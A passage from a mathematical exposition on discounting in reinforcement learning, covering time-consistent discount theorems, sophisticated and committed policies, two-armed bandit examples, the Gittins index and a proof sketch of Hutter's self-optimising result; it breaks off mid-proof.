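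An agent with quadratic weights, 1/(t(t + 1)), makes the first comparison at step 1. The payments arrive at steps 31 and 32 and are worth 100/(31 · 32) = 0.1008 and 110/(32 · 33) = 0.1042, so the agent plans to wait for the second. At step 31 the weights are the same, so it still waits.

| Weights | 100, thirty days ahead | 110, thirty days ahead | 100, on the day | 110, on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
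| Hyperbolic, by delay | 3.23 | 3.44 | 100 | 55 |
| Quadratic, by delay | 0.1008 | 0.1042 | 50 | 18.3 |
| Quadratic, by step | 0.1008 | 0.1042 | 0.1008 | 0.1042 |

The middle row restarts the quadratic formula at every step, so a delay of n days has weight 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). The preference then reverses, although the bottom row uses the same formula. A programmer can cause the same kind of reversal by resetting the clock of an agent with power weights.

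The quadratic agent waits one step for 110 instead of taking 100 only if the 100 comes after step 20. If the payments come at steps 11 and 12, it takes the 100, as it had planned at step 1.

### Which discounts are consistent

*General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) lets the agent use a different discount vector d^k = (d^k_1, d^k_2, …) at each step k. The weights can depend on delay, date, age or any combination of these. One reason to allow this is that people seem to look further ahead as they grow up. Children plan for months or a few years, while adults also think about retirement.

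The model also allows weights with an infinite sum, provided the expected weighted reward still to come goes to zero uniformly over all policies. This uniformity requirement, which the 2011 version didn't have, excludes the undiscounted cash-in problem.

A discount is time consistent if, in every environment and from every history at step k or later, d^1 and d^k have the same optimal policies. The characterisation theorem states that this holds exactly when, for each k, there is a number α_k > 0 such that

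d^k_t = α_k · d^1_t for all t ≥ k.

A discount is consistent only if each later vector is a rescaling of the first over the remaining steps. The Bayes mixture ξ is itself an environment, so a Bayes-optimal agent with a consistent discount also keeps to its plans while it learns.

The proof that rescaling is enough starts from any history at step k or later. Only rewards from that point on count, so the value of every policy under d^k is α_k times its value under d^1. Multiplying all values by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are best.

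For the other direction, suppose the discount is consistent. Consider an environment in which the agent chooses at step k between a reward of 1 at some later step t and no reward. If d^1_t is positive and d^k_t is zero, taking the reward is the only optimal choice under d^1, while both choices are optimal under d^k. That contradicts consistency, and the same argument works with the two vectors swapped. So d^1 and d^k are positive at the same steps from k on.

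Now suppose that d^k is not a rescaling of d^1 over these steps. Then there are two steps t_1 and t_2, with positive weights, for which the ratios

d^1_{t_2}/d^1_{t_1} and d^k_{t_2}/d^k_{t_1}

differ. Let r be the number halfway between them, and offer the agent either r at step t_1 or 1 at step t_2. It takes r exactly when r is larger than its ratio. Since r lies between the two ratios, one vector favours r and the other favours 1, which again contradicts consistency. If r is above 1, dividing both payments by r brings them back into [0,1]. This completes the proof. (The printed proof swaps the names of the preferred policies at this point, which doesn't affect the argument.)

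The payments of 100 and 110 are an offer of this kind, because 100/110 = 0.91 lies between the hyperbolic agent's ratio thirty days ahead (31/32 = 0.97) and its ratio on the day (0.5).

### Why power weights survive Strotz's result

Strotz showed that a sliding discount is consistent only if it is geometric. In discrete time this follows from the theorem in two lines. Under a sliding discount, the agent at step 2 gives step t + 1 the weight that it gave step t when it was at step 1, so d^2_{t+1} = d^1_t. Consistency requires d^2_{t+1} = α_2 · d^1_{t+1}. Therefore

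d^1_{t+1} = d^1_t/α_2,

and each weight is a constant fraction 1/α_2 of the one before. If the weights are summable, this fraction is below 1 and the discount is geometric.

Power weights are consistent because they are attached to calendar dates and don't shift as the agent moves forward in time. Every calendar discount is consistent, with α_k = 1 for all k, and up to rescaling there are no other consistent discounts. Fixed lifetimes and subgeometric, near-harmonic and universal weights are therefore consistent too. Strotz's own model also allows power discounts. It multiplies a function of the delay by a utility that may depend on the date, and his result restricts only the function of the delay. Keeping that function constant and including the power weights γ_t in the dated utility gives a power discount.

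*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) separates two properties of geometric discounting. Let D(s,t) be the factor that an agent at time s applies to a payoff at time t, with D(s,s) = 1. Discounting is multiplicative if D(s,t) = D(s,u) · D(u,t) for every time u between s and t, and homogeneous if D(s,t) depends only on the delay t − s. Under mild conditions, discounting with both properties must be exponential, which in discrete time means geometric.

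For quadratic weights, D(s,t) = γ_t/γ_s. The factor from step 1 to step 3 is 1/6, which is the product of the factors from step 1 to step 2 (1/3) and from step 2 to step 3 (1/2). But the factor for a one-step delay has changed from 1/3 to 1/2. With hyperbolic weights, the one-step factor is always 1/2, but the two-step factor is 1/3 instead of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

Ko and Huh claim in their abstract that violating either property breaks standard dynamic programming, but their analysis supports a weaker conclusion. If the weights are multiplicative but not homogeneous, the recursion still works, but the best action can depend on the time as well as the state. An agent with power weights therefore has to know its age. If a programmer leaves the step number out of its inputs, the agent may lose consistency, because, as *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) points out, forcing a fixed policy onto a problem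 whose best policy changes over time violates consistency.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave a well-known defence of geometric, or exponential, discounting in 1960. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises his result as showing that discounting must be exponential if preferences depend on relative delays rather than dates and earlier rewards are better than later ones. A designer who chooses power weights gives up the first condition. The agent's patience then depends on when its clock started, which is a real drawback, but the agent still keeps to its plans.

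### Small inconsistencies

In practice, a computer stores weights with rounding errors, and these may differ each time the agent plans. Lattimore and Hutter's continuity theorem bounds the resulting loss. Measure the change in the weights from one step to the next by

Δ_k = |d^k_{k+1} − d^{k+1}_{k+1}| + |d^k_{k+2} − d^{k+1}_{k+2}| + …

Define the regret as the value of the best plan at step 1 minus the value of what the agent goes on to do. The weights d^1 apply to both values, and neither is divided by a tail sum. Then

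regret ≤ ε + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_{t−1},

where t is the first step from which no policy can expect more than ε of further value under d^1.

The proof uses a chain of policies. Let π_k copy the agent's actual behaviour before step k and follow the best plan under d^k from step k on. Then π_1 is the original plan, and π_t matches the agent's behaviour before step t, after which the choice of actions can change the value by at most ε. The remaining step is to bound the advantage of π_1 over π_t.

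We compare π_k with π_t under d^k. The two policies act alike through step k, so switching the weights to d^{k+1} changes the difference between their values by at most Δ_k. Under the new weights, π_{k+1} is at least as good as π_k, so replacing π_k with π_{k+1} can't reduce the advantage over π_t. We repeat this step until k = t, adding at most Δ_k to the bound each time. At that point we are comparing π_t with itself, so the advantage is zero.

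Suppose each stored weight has a relative error of at most ρ, and the errors change at every step. Then Δ_k is at most 2ρΓ_{k+1}. For geometric weights, these bounds add up to 2ργ²/(1 − γ)², or a fraction 2ργ/(1 − γ) of the total weight. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 10^(−7), roughly the accuracy of 32-bit floating-point numbers, the agent loses at most 0.002% of the total weight.

The guarantee is weaker for an old agent with quadratic weights. Lattimore and Hutter note that the theorem extends to later starting steps. Starting at step n and dividing by Γ_n = 1/n, the bound is about

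n/t + 2ρn · ln(t/n)

for any t after n. With the same ρ and t equal to five million, this is about three millionths at step 1 but 0.52 at step one million. The agent replans many times within its long horizon, and the errors can add up. The simple remedy is to compute γ_t from t by the same routine every time. The rounded weights are then identical whenever the agent plans, so they form a consistent discount of their own.

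Lattimore and Hutter also consider an agent that can search only N steps ahead. It drops all weights beyond that point, which makes a consistent discount inconsistent. They show that the regret at step 1 is small if N is large enough. For quadratic weights and an agent at step n, the theorem bounds the loss by a share n/(n + 2N) of the weight within the search. With a search of 100 steps, this share is about 0.5% at step 1. At step 10,000 it is 98%, and the bound is too weak to be useful, so the search depth has to grow with the agent's age.

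The theorem's bound can't be improved much in general. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that always ignores its next reward and counts those after it, up to a final step. At every step it can start a stream of rewards, but the stream gives slightly more reward if it starts one step later. The agent keeps waiting and loses nearly the full amount the bound allows.

### An agent that expects to change its mind

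Strotz described three ways of dealing with an inconsistent discount. A person may fail to notice the problem and keep revising their plans, like a spendthrift. They may commit themselves in advance, as Strotz did by taking his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though he could have earned interest by being paid sooner. Or they may choose the best of the plans they will actually follow.

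Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, define naive, resolute and sophisticated policies. A naive policy makes a new optimal plan at every step and takes the plan's first action. A resolute, or committed, policy maximises value as weighed at the start. A sophisticated policy takes the best action given what it will do later. In their example, a person who weights rewards by 1/(1 + delay) can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefits (+30), or go home at either of the first two steps for 0. From the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

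Lattimore and Hutter treat the sophisticated case as a game with one player for each time step. Player k chooses only the action at step k and weights rewards by d^k. In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 or continue for a reward of 1. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2, or take another 1 there and 3 at step 3. At step 1, the weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so taking the 4 is worth 8, taking the 3 at step 2 is worth 5, and continuing to step 3 is worth 9. At step 2, however, the weights for the remaining two steps are 3 and 1, so taking the 3 is worth 9 and continuing is worth only 6.

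| Policy | What it does in the game | Value at step 1 | What it does about the gym | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | continues to the end | 9 | buys and exercises | 1 |
| Naive | continues, then takes 3 | 5 | buys, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | takes 4 at once | 8 | goes home at once | 0 |

A policy is an equilibrium of this game if, after any history, no player can gain by changing only its own action. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium always exists under their assumptions. They cut off all rewards after some step and find an equilibrium of the finite game by working backwards from the end. They then move the cut-off later and later. Because there are finitely many actions and percepts, some subsequence of these equilibria agrees on longer and longer initial stretches, and so converges to a limiting policy. Rewards beyond the cut-off matter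 less and less, so no player can gain by deviating from the limiting policy.

The proof relies on policies that can depend on the full history. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008) recount that Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari built a game with no equilibrium if each player's choice may depend only on the current state (*Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*).

Equilibria aren't always unique. In the cash-in problem with a moving window of 2, where a naive agent waits for ever, one equilibrium has the agent ready to cash in at every even step, so it collects 1/2 at step 2. In another, it is ready at every odd step from step 3 on, so it collects 2/3 at step 3. Each is stable because a player that waits when it is meant to cash in knows that the next player will wait too, and no player counts rewards after that. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the agent, when it faces the first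 real offer, could pick the equilibrium it prefers, which here is the one that yields 2/3. But they regard the choice between equilibria as a further reason to use consistent discounts. Ekeland and Lazrak find a continuum of equilibria in a model of economic growth in which the government's discount rate differs from that of its citizens.

Strotz thought that a sophisticated planner would behave like a geometric discounter whose rate matches the slope of the true discount at zero delay. In Lattimore and Hutter's more general setting, there may be no single discount vector that reproduces the equilibrium. In their example, chance sends the agent into either the game above or a copy where the 3 at step 2 is replaced by a 1. In the original game, the agent takes the 4. In the copy, it is not tempted to stop at step 2, so it continues and receives 1, 1 and 3. No single vector can produce both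 choices, because it would have to rank the 4 above that sequence in one game and below it in the other, although the rewards arrive at the same steps in both.

Later work often looks for sophisticated policies. Ko and Huh seek an optimal policy if the weights are multiplicative and an equilibrium otherwise. *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (2026) studies when to stop a process, and reaches the sophisticated solution by repeatedly solving naive problems, if impatience falls with delay. But being sophisticated doesn't remove the loss, since the sophisticated person in the gym example gets 0 although 1 was available.

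Commitment is usually the better choice for someone building an agent, and it may have few drawbacks. A committed agent with hyperbolic weights keeps using the weights from its first step, which makes them a calendar discount. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, describe this as a change that an AI system might make to itself, replacing 1/(1 + delay) with 1/(1 + delay + m), where m is the time since the change. They warn that the system might be unable or unwilling to make the change. They also note that relativity would make m harder to measure, since a copy sent to another solar system would return with a different elapsed time. A single agent that counts its own steps doesn't have this problem, but two copies with different step counts could still disagree about the same future rewards.

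### A test for any proposed discount

The weight can be written as a formula in the current step k and the reward's step t. The discount is consistent exactly when, for t ≥ k, this formula is a positive factor that depends only on k times a factor that depends only on t. If the formula is too complicated to factor, one can compute the ratio of the weights of two future steps at different values of k and check whether it changes. The table does this for steps 10 and 11.

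| Discount | Weight of step 11 / weight of step 10, from step 1 | The same ratio, from step 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | passes |
| Fixed lifetime, m = 100 | 1 | 1 | passes |
| Quadratic, by step | 0.83 | 0.83 | passes |
| Quadratic, by delay | 0.83 | 0.33 | fails |
| Hyperbolic, by delay | 0.91 | 0.50 | fails |
| Moving window of 10 | 0 | 1 | fails |

One pair of unequal ratios is enough to reject a discount, but accepting one requires equal ratios for every pair of steps and every k up to the earlier step, with zero weights in the same places. Two unequal ratios also give a test case for the agent, using a reward that lies between them. With quadratic weights by delay, the weight of step 11 relative to step 10 is 0.83 at step 1 and 0.33 at step 10, so a reward of 0.5 works. Offered 0.5 at step 10 or 1 at step 11, the agent plans at step 1 to wait,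 but at step 10 it takes the 0.5.

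## A two-armed bandit that shows why the discount matters

An agent pulls one of two levers, or arms, at each step. The known arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The unknown arm is either good and always gives 1, or bad and always gives 0, and the agent assigns a prior weight of 0.01 to its being good. One pull of the unknown arm reveals which it is. Pulling the known arm teaches the agent nothing about the unknown one, because the known arm gives the same reward in both environments.

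The agent therefore only has to decide when, if ever, to try the unknown arm. After trying it, the agent keeps pulling whichever arm gives more reward.

### When a pull is worth its price

Compare a first pull at step t with never pulling. If the arm is good, the agent gains 0.5 at step t and at every later step. If it is bad, the agent loses 0.5 once. The expected gain, weighted but not divided by a tail sum, is

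G(t) = 0.01 · 0.5 · Γ_t − 0.99 · 0.5 · γ_t = 0.005 · Γ_t − 0.495 · γ_t.

This is positive when the quasi-horizon Γ_t/γ_t is above 99. The odds against a good arm are 99 to 1, so a pull beats never pulling when the quasi-horizon exceeds those odds.

The agent can also choose between pulling now and pulling one step later. Since Γ_t − Γ_{t+1} = γ_t,

G(t) − G(t+1) = 0.005 · γ_t − 0.495 · (γ_t − γ_{t+1}) = 0.495 · γ_{t+1} − 0.49 · γ_t.

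Pulling at t therefore beats pulling at t + 1 exactly when

γ_{t+1}/γ_t > 0.49/0.495 = 98/99 ≈ 0.990.

Under geometric weights the ratio is γ at every step. With γ = 0.95 this is too low, so the agent always prefers to delay the pull. The quasi-horizon is 20 at every age, far below 99, so G(t) is always negative and the agent never pulls. If the arm is good, the agent earns 0.5 per step for ever, while an informed agent would earn 1. The gap in value remains 0.5 at every step, and the agent's probability that the arm is good stays at 0.01.

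With γ = 0.99 the quasi-horizon is 100, just enough, and the agent pulls at step 1. But a larger γ only moves the problem to a smaller prior. If a good arm has prior weight p, the odds against it are (1 − p)/p, and a geometric agent never pulls when these exceed 1/(1 − γ), or equivalently when

p < (1 − γ)/(2 − γ).

The right-hand side is positive for every γ below 1, so for each such γ some prior produces the failure. For γ = 0.95, any p below 0.048 produces it, and for γ = 0.999, any p below 0.000999 does.

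With quadratic weights the ratio γ_{t+1}/γ_t is t/(t + 2), which equals 98/99 at t = 196 and is larger afterwards. The agent pulls at step 196, though pulling at step 197 would be equally good. For a general prior p below 1/2, the agent prefers pulling now to pulling one step later exactly when t exceeds 2/p − 4, so it eventually tries the arm however unlikely the arm is to be good.

| Prior weight of a good arm | Geometric, 0.95 | Geometric, 0.99 | Geometric, 0.999 | Quadratic |
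|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | step 1 | step 1 | step 1 | step 16 |
| 0.01 | never | step 1 | step 1 | step 196 |
| 0.001 | never | never | step 1 | step 1,996 |
| 0.0001 | never | never | never | step 19,996 |

The geometric agent pulls at once or not at all, because it faces the same calculation at every age. The quadratic agent always pulls eventually, but it can take a very long time. Agents with other weights whose ratio goes to 1 behave similarly. With p = 0.01, an agent with near-harmonic weights pulls at step 138, and one with the subgeometric weights described earlier pulls at about step 2,500.

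### Why the quadratic agent waits until step 196

The quadratic agent's quasi-horizon is t + 1, so from step 99 on, pulling is better than never pulling. The agent still waits another 97 steps because the offer stays open and, during those steps, pulling later is better than pulling now.

If the agent waits one step, it gives up the 0.5 it would have gained at step t from a good arm, which lowers its expected value by 0.005 · γ_t. Waiting also moves the likely loss of 0.5 to a later step with a smaller weight, which raises its expected value by 0.495 · (γ_t − γ_{t+1}). For quadratic weights, the increase is 198/(t + 2) times the decrease. This ratio is nearly 2 at step 99 and exactly 1 at step 196. Judged from step 99, a pull at step 196 has about 25 times the expected gain of an immediate pull.

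The agent delays because successive weights differ too much at early steps. If the designer starts the clock at 1,000, successive weights are close enough that the agent pulls on its first step. An agent with a fixed lifetime of 100 steps also pulls on its first step, because equal weights give it no reason to postpone a loss.

The quadratic agent also does well when another policy has wasted the early steps, as the definition of self-optimising requires. If it takes over at step 1,000 and the unknown arm is still untried, it pulls that arm immediately. If the arm is bad, the pull lowers the agent's value by 0.5/1,001, or about 0.0005. This loss is smaller the later the agent takes over.

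### A policy that works in both environments

Suppose a policy pulls the unknown arm once at step 1, then keeps pulling whichever arm is better. From step 2 on, it earns as much as an informed agent in either environment, so its performance from then on is optimal under any discount. But the Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.95 does not choose this policy.

| Policy, valued at step 1 with γ = 0.95 | Good arm | Bad arm | Mixture ξ |
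|---|---|---|---|
| Pull once, then keep the better arm | 1 | 0.475 | 0.480 |
| Never pull | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 |

The single wasted step reduces value by 0.025, because the first reward carries a twentieth of the total weight. This loss is small next to the 0.5 the agent would gain if the arm is good, but it is 99 times as likely. Given its prior and its weights, the agent is therefore right not to pull the arm.

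A designer therefore can't assume that a Bayes-optimal agent will do well in the long run just because some policy does well in every environment of the class. This example doesn't contradict Hutter's general theorem, which requires a policy that also does well when it takes over late. No such policy exists with γ = 0.95, because the first pull of a bad arm reduces value by 0.025 at any age.

Hutter proves that the Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal for every class, without any such condition. No other policy can do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, because it would then have a higher value in ξ. In the bandit, pulling once does better if the arm is good and worse if it is bad, so it doesn't contradict this. Pareto optimality is a weak guarantee here, because an agent can ignore a good arm forever and still satisfy it.

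### Giving up on a good arm

In this bandit the agent fails by never starting to explore. In the older literature payoffs are random, so an agent can start exploring, have bad luck and stop too soon. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the subject to a 1933 paper by Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, who wanted trials to direct patients towards the better treatment while data were still coming in. The name "two-armed bandit" dates from 1956.

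Suppose the unknown arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad, each case has prior weight 1/2, and the known arm still gives 0.5. Each success multiplies the odds that the unknown arm is good by 4, and each failure divides them by 4, so the agent's beliefs depend only on the difference between successes and failures. Under geometric weights, the agent therefore plays the unknown arm until failures outnumber successes by some number N, then switches to the known arm. It never switches back, because playing the known arm changes neither its beliefs nor its horizon.

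To find the best N, let T be the number of pulls until failures have gained one on successes, and let g and b be the expected values of γ^T for a good and a bad arm (counting γ^T as zero if this never happens). The first pull fails with probability 0.2 on a good arm. Otherwise failures have two places to make up, so

g = γ · (0.2 + 0.8 · g²),

and b satisfies the same equation with 0.2 and 0.8 exchanged. The agent's value at the start is 0.5 + 0.15 · (b^N − g^N). For γ = 0.95, g is 0.230 and b is 0.921, which gives 0.604, 0.619 and 0.615 for N = 1, 2 and 3. The agent should quit when failures lead by two. On a good arm this happens sooner or later with probability (0.2/0.8)², or 1/16.

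| γ | Quits when failures lead by | Chance of abandoning a good arm for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 6.3% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 0.999 | 5 | 0.1% |

A larger γ makes the mistake rarer, but no γ below 1 rules it out. Economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each available price. He proved that a seller following the optimal policy for discounted profits has a positive probability of charging the wrong price for ever. Two sellers with the same beliefs and the same kind of customers can settle on different prices because their first customers behaved differently.

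Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, generalised Rothschild's result to a much wider range of payoff distributions. With independent arms and geometric discounting, the optimal policy has a positive probability of never settling on the best arm. This happens because the data are endogenous, meaning that the agent's own choices determine which data it gets.

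Discounting doesn't always prevent learning. Easley and Kiefer's *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (1988) studies a more general control problem and shows that the agent's beliefs converge under general conditions, though not necessarily to the truth. Complete learning is optimal in some of the paper's cases and not in others.

Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, describe a class of bandits in which the optimal policy settles on the best arm with probability 1, even with geometric weights. The average payoff of each arm is a known linear function of a single unknown number, so pulling any arm provides information about all the others. The result breaks down if one arm has a payoff that doesn't depend on the unknown number. Mersereau and colleagues call such an arm a retirement option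 and prove, for normally distributed payoffs, that an optimal agent may wrongly settle on it whenever there are beliefs under which it looks strictly best. The known arm that pays 0.5 is a retirement option. If the arms are independent, an optimal agent can settle on the wrong one even when every arm is unknown, because pulling one arm teaches it nothing about the others.

### The Gittins index

Computing the optimal policy for several unknown arms is hard because the plan depends on the agent's beliefs about all of them at once. Jacko quotes the statistician Peter Whittle's story that the problem so exhausted Allied analysts in the Second World War that somebody suggested dropping it over Germany. John Gittins solved it for geometric weights in the 1970s, at first working with David Jones.

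For each arm, consider playing it alone from now on and stopping at a time of your choice, which may depend on the payoffs so far. The Gittins index is the largest achievable ratio

E[r_1 + γ·r_2 + … + γ^(τ−1)·r_τ] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)],

where r_1, r_2, … are the arm's successive payoffs and τ is the number of pulls before stopping, at least one. The ratio is a payoff per unit of discounted time. The theorem, as *Bandit theory part I* (2016) states it, is that always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal, provided that the prior treats the arms as independent and the discount is geometric. Each index depends on one arm only, so a problem with ten arms becomes ten small ones.

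For the unknown arm in the first example, the best plan is to pull once, stop after a 0 and continue for ever after a 1. Its index is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − γ)).

With p = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the index is 0.168. The expected payoff of one pull is only 0.01, so nearly all of the index is the value of what the agent might learn. The index is still below 0.5, so the agent stays with the known arm. With γ = 0.99 the index is 0.503 and the agent pulls, which agrees with the earlier calculation. The index therefore computes the same policy that leads to incomplete learning.

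The theorem generally fails for other weights, as an example with a fixed lifetime of two steps shows. Arm A either always pays 1 or never pays, with equal probability. Arm B always pays 1 with probability 0.3, and otherwise pays 1 with probability 0.5 on each pull. If these are the only arms, starting with A yields 1.325 on average and starting with B yields 1.300, so A is the better first choice. Now add an arm that is known to pay 0.66 on each pull. Starting with A then yields 1.330, starting with B yields 1.356, and playing the new arm twice yields 1.320. B is now the better first choice, although nothing about A or B has changed. An index computed for each arm separately would rank A and B the same way in both cases.

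Kelly's *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One* (1981) showed that, for arms with payoffs of 0 or 1 and a common prior, the optimal policy under geometric discounting tends to the rule of least failures as the discount factor approaches one. This rule always pulls the arm that has failed least often. An agent that followed it would never abandon an arm for good, but it wouldn't settle on the best one either. If two arms pay with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the agent keeps their failures level by pulling the better arm twice as often as the other, so it averages 0.867 per pull instead of the 0.9 it would get from the better arm alone.

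### Bandits with other discount sequences

Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, allowed arbitrary discount sequences in a problem with one known and one unknown arm. Their main theorem is that if the sequence is regular, meaning that Γ_{t+1}/Γ_t never increases, an agent that has once chosen the known arm should stay with it forever. The theorem covers fixed lifetimes and geometric weights, two cases that others had solved in 1956.

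The quadratic agent does the opposite and leaves the known arm after 195 steps. Its weights aren't regular, because Γ_{t+1}/Γ_t is t/(t + 1), which rises towards 1. Weights are regular when the quasi-horizon, Γ_t/γ_t, never grows. The first example shows that the theorem needs this condition. If the quasi-horizon grows between two steps, there is a prior whose odds against a good arm lie between the quasi-horizon's values at those steps. An agent with that prior declines to pull at the earlier step, where pulling is worse than never pulling, and pulls later.

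Berry and Fristedt's 1985 monograph extended the treatment of general discounting, and Hutter describes it as the only other serious analysis of general discounts he knew of. He adds that regular discounts have a bounded horizon and so don't lead to self-optimising policies. The structural theorem and the long-run guarantee thus apply to different weights. Regularity makes the optimal policy easy to describe because the agent never reconsiders, but this also prevents it from correcting for early bad luck. Under quadratic weights, an agent that has given up on an arm goes back to it once its horizon is long enough. Hutter believed that his convergence result for such weights was new even for bandits.

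### No loss by the agent's own measure

A defender of geometric weights can reply that the agent in all these examples loses nothing by its own objective. In the bandit with random payoffs and γ = 0.95, waiting until failures lead by three would cut the risk of abandoning a good arm from 6.3% to 1.6%, but it would also lower the agent's expected value by 0.004. The agent's weights are also time-consistent, so it would make the same decision again at step one million.

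The reply is sound if γ expresses what the designer wants. For example, if the agent has a 5% chance of being switched off after every step, it has only about a 0.6% chance of reaching step 100, so rewards after that hardly matter. Lattimore and Hutter likewise explain that the geometric agent stops exploring because the extra knowledge would increase its rewards too late to count.

It is much weaker if the designer took γ = 0.95 from a textbook and plans to run the agent for a million steps. If rewards are summed over that lifetime without discounting, one pull of the first unknown arm has an expected loss of 0.495 and an expected gain of 5,000.

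## When the Bayes-optimal agent is self-optimising

With quadratic weights, the agent in the bandit tries the unknown arm sooner or later, however unlikely a good arm seemed at the start. Hutter proved a theorem in 2002 that covers this case and many others. Suppose that for a class M and a discount sequence there are policies π_1, π_2, π_3, …, one for each time step, whose shortfall

δ_ν(t) = V^∗_ν(h_t) − V^(π_t)_ν(h_t)

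goes to zero with ν-probability 1 in every environment ν in M. Write V^ξ_μ(h_t) for the value that the Bayes-optimal policy has in μ. Then, for every μ in M,

V^∗_μ(h_t) − V^ξ_μ(h_t) → 0 with μ-probability 1.

The premise is necessary as well as sufficient, because if the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimising, the sequence with that policy as every term satisfies the premise. The theorem assumes nothing else about how the environments in M work, so they may have hidden states or depend on the whole history. The prior weights can take any positive values.

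Each policy in the sequence only has to do well from the step at which it takes over, so π_500 may have nothing in common with π_501. The theorem uses such a sequence to derive a guarantee for a single time-consistent policy.

### The proof

Let w_ν(h_t) be the posterior weight of ν after history h_t. Given that history, the mixture's probability for any continuation is the average of the environments' probabilities, weighted by w_ν(h_t). Value is an expectation over continuations, so for every policy π

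V^π_ξ(h_t) = Σ_ν w_ν(h_t) · V^π_ν(h_t).

Now take the Bayes-optimal agent's shortfall in the true environment and multiply it by the posterior weight of μ:

w_μ(h_t) · [V^∗_μ − V^ξ_μ] ≤ Σ_ν w_ν(h_t) · [V^∗_ν − V^ξ_ν] ≤ Σ_ν w_ν(h_t) · δ_ν(t).

The first step adds the corresponding terms for all other environments, none of which is negative. The second replaces the Bayes-optimal policy with π_t. This can only increase the sum, because no policy has a higher value in the mixture than the Bayes-optimal one. Dividing by w_μ(h_t) gives

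V^∗_μ(h_t) − V^ξ_μ(h_t) ≤ (1/w_μ(h_t)) · Σ_ν w_ν(h_t) · δ_ν(t).

In the bandit with prior weight 0.01 on a good arm, suppose π_t pulls the untried arm immediately. It loses nothing if the arm is good and 0.5 · γ_t/Γ_t if it is bad. When the arm is good, the right-hand side of the bound is therefore 49.5/(t + 1) under quadratic weights, which goes to zero as t grows. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.95, it is 2.475 at every age, so the bound is uninformative because no shortfall can exceed 1.

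The right-hand side goes to zero if the average shortfall does and if w_μ(h_t) stays away from zero. Hutter proves the second part by looking at the inverse weight, 1/w_μ(h_t). After a percept e, Bayes's rule multiplies the inverse weight by ξ(e)/μ(e), where both probabilities are conditional on the history and the action. The expected factor, when μ generates the percept, is

Σ_e μ(e) · ξ(e)/μ(e) ≤ 1,

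where the sum runs over the percepts that μ allows. The inverse weight therefore doesn't rise on average. In the box example from the beginning, ν_1 pays with probability 0.9 and has prior weight 0.20, so its inverse weight is 5. If ν_1 is the true environment, one press leaves an inverse weight of 2.11 with probability 0.9 and of 31 with probability 0.1. The average is again 5.

A quantity that never rises on average is called a supermartingale, and Joseph Doob proved that a non-negative supermartingale converges to a finite limit with probability 1. The inverse weight therefore stays bounded along almost every history, so w_μ(h_t) stays above some positive number.

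The probability that the true environment's posterior weight ever falls to 1/c of its prior weight or lower is at most 1/c. So with probability at least 95%, the posterior weight never falls below a twentieth of the prior weight. Hutter notes that, for finite classes, if the policies π_t approach the optimum at some rate, then with probability 1 − ε the Bayes-optimal agent does so at the same rate, up to a constant factor proportional to 1/ε.

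### Where the original proof is brief

Hutter cites a lemma to show that the average shortfall goes to zero. By this lemma, if each δ_ν(t) goes to zero and none exceeds 1, then the weighted average Σ_ν w_ν · δ_ν(t) also goes to zero. For any ε > 0, finitely many environments carry all but ε of the weight, and their shortfalls all eventually fall below ε. From then on, those environments add less than ε to the sum, and the others add at most ε because their shortfalls never exceed 1.

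The lemma assumes fixed weights, but posterior weights change over time. Suppose that M contains ν_1, ν_2, ν_3, … and that the shortfall in ν_n is 1 up to step n and 0 afterwards. Each shortfall goes to zero, but if the posterior put all its weight on ν_t at each step t, the weighted average would always be 1.

The probabilities don't match either. By the premise, the shortfall in ν disappears along histories that ν generates. But μ generates the agent's histories, and along these the shortfall in ν might never get smaller.

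Both problems disappear once one knows how posterior weights behave in the long run. Fix any policy for choosing the actions and, for the moment, let the mixture ξ generate the percepts. The expected next value of w_ν(h_t) is then

Σ_e ξ(e) · w_ν(h_t) · ν(e)/ξ(e) = w_ν(h_t),

so each posterior weight stays the same on average. Since it also lies between 0 and 1, it converges with ξ-probability 1 to a limit w_ν(∞), and the expected value of this limit is the prior weight w_ν.

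The limits of the posterior weights sum to at most 1, because no finite group of posterior weights ever sums to more than 1. The expected value of their sum is the sum of the prior weights, which is 1, so the limits must sum to exactly 1 with probability 1.

The posterior weights of some finite set of environments therefore have limits that sum to more than 1 − ε, and from some step on the weights themselves sum to more than 1 − ε. The other environments then have a total weight below ε and add less than ε to the average shortfall. So the weight can't keep moving to environments where the policies are not yet close to optimal.

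For the mismatch in probabilities, let A be the event that δ_ν(t) fails to go to zero. The premise gives A a ν-probability of zero. The ratio ν(h_t)/ξ(h_t) equals w_ν(h_t)/w_ν, and in the limit it converts probabilities under ξ into probabilities under ν:

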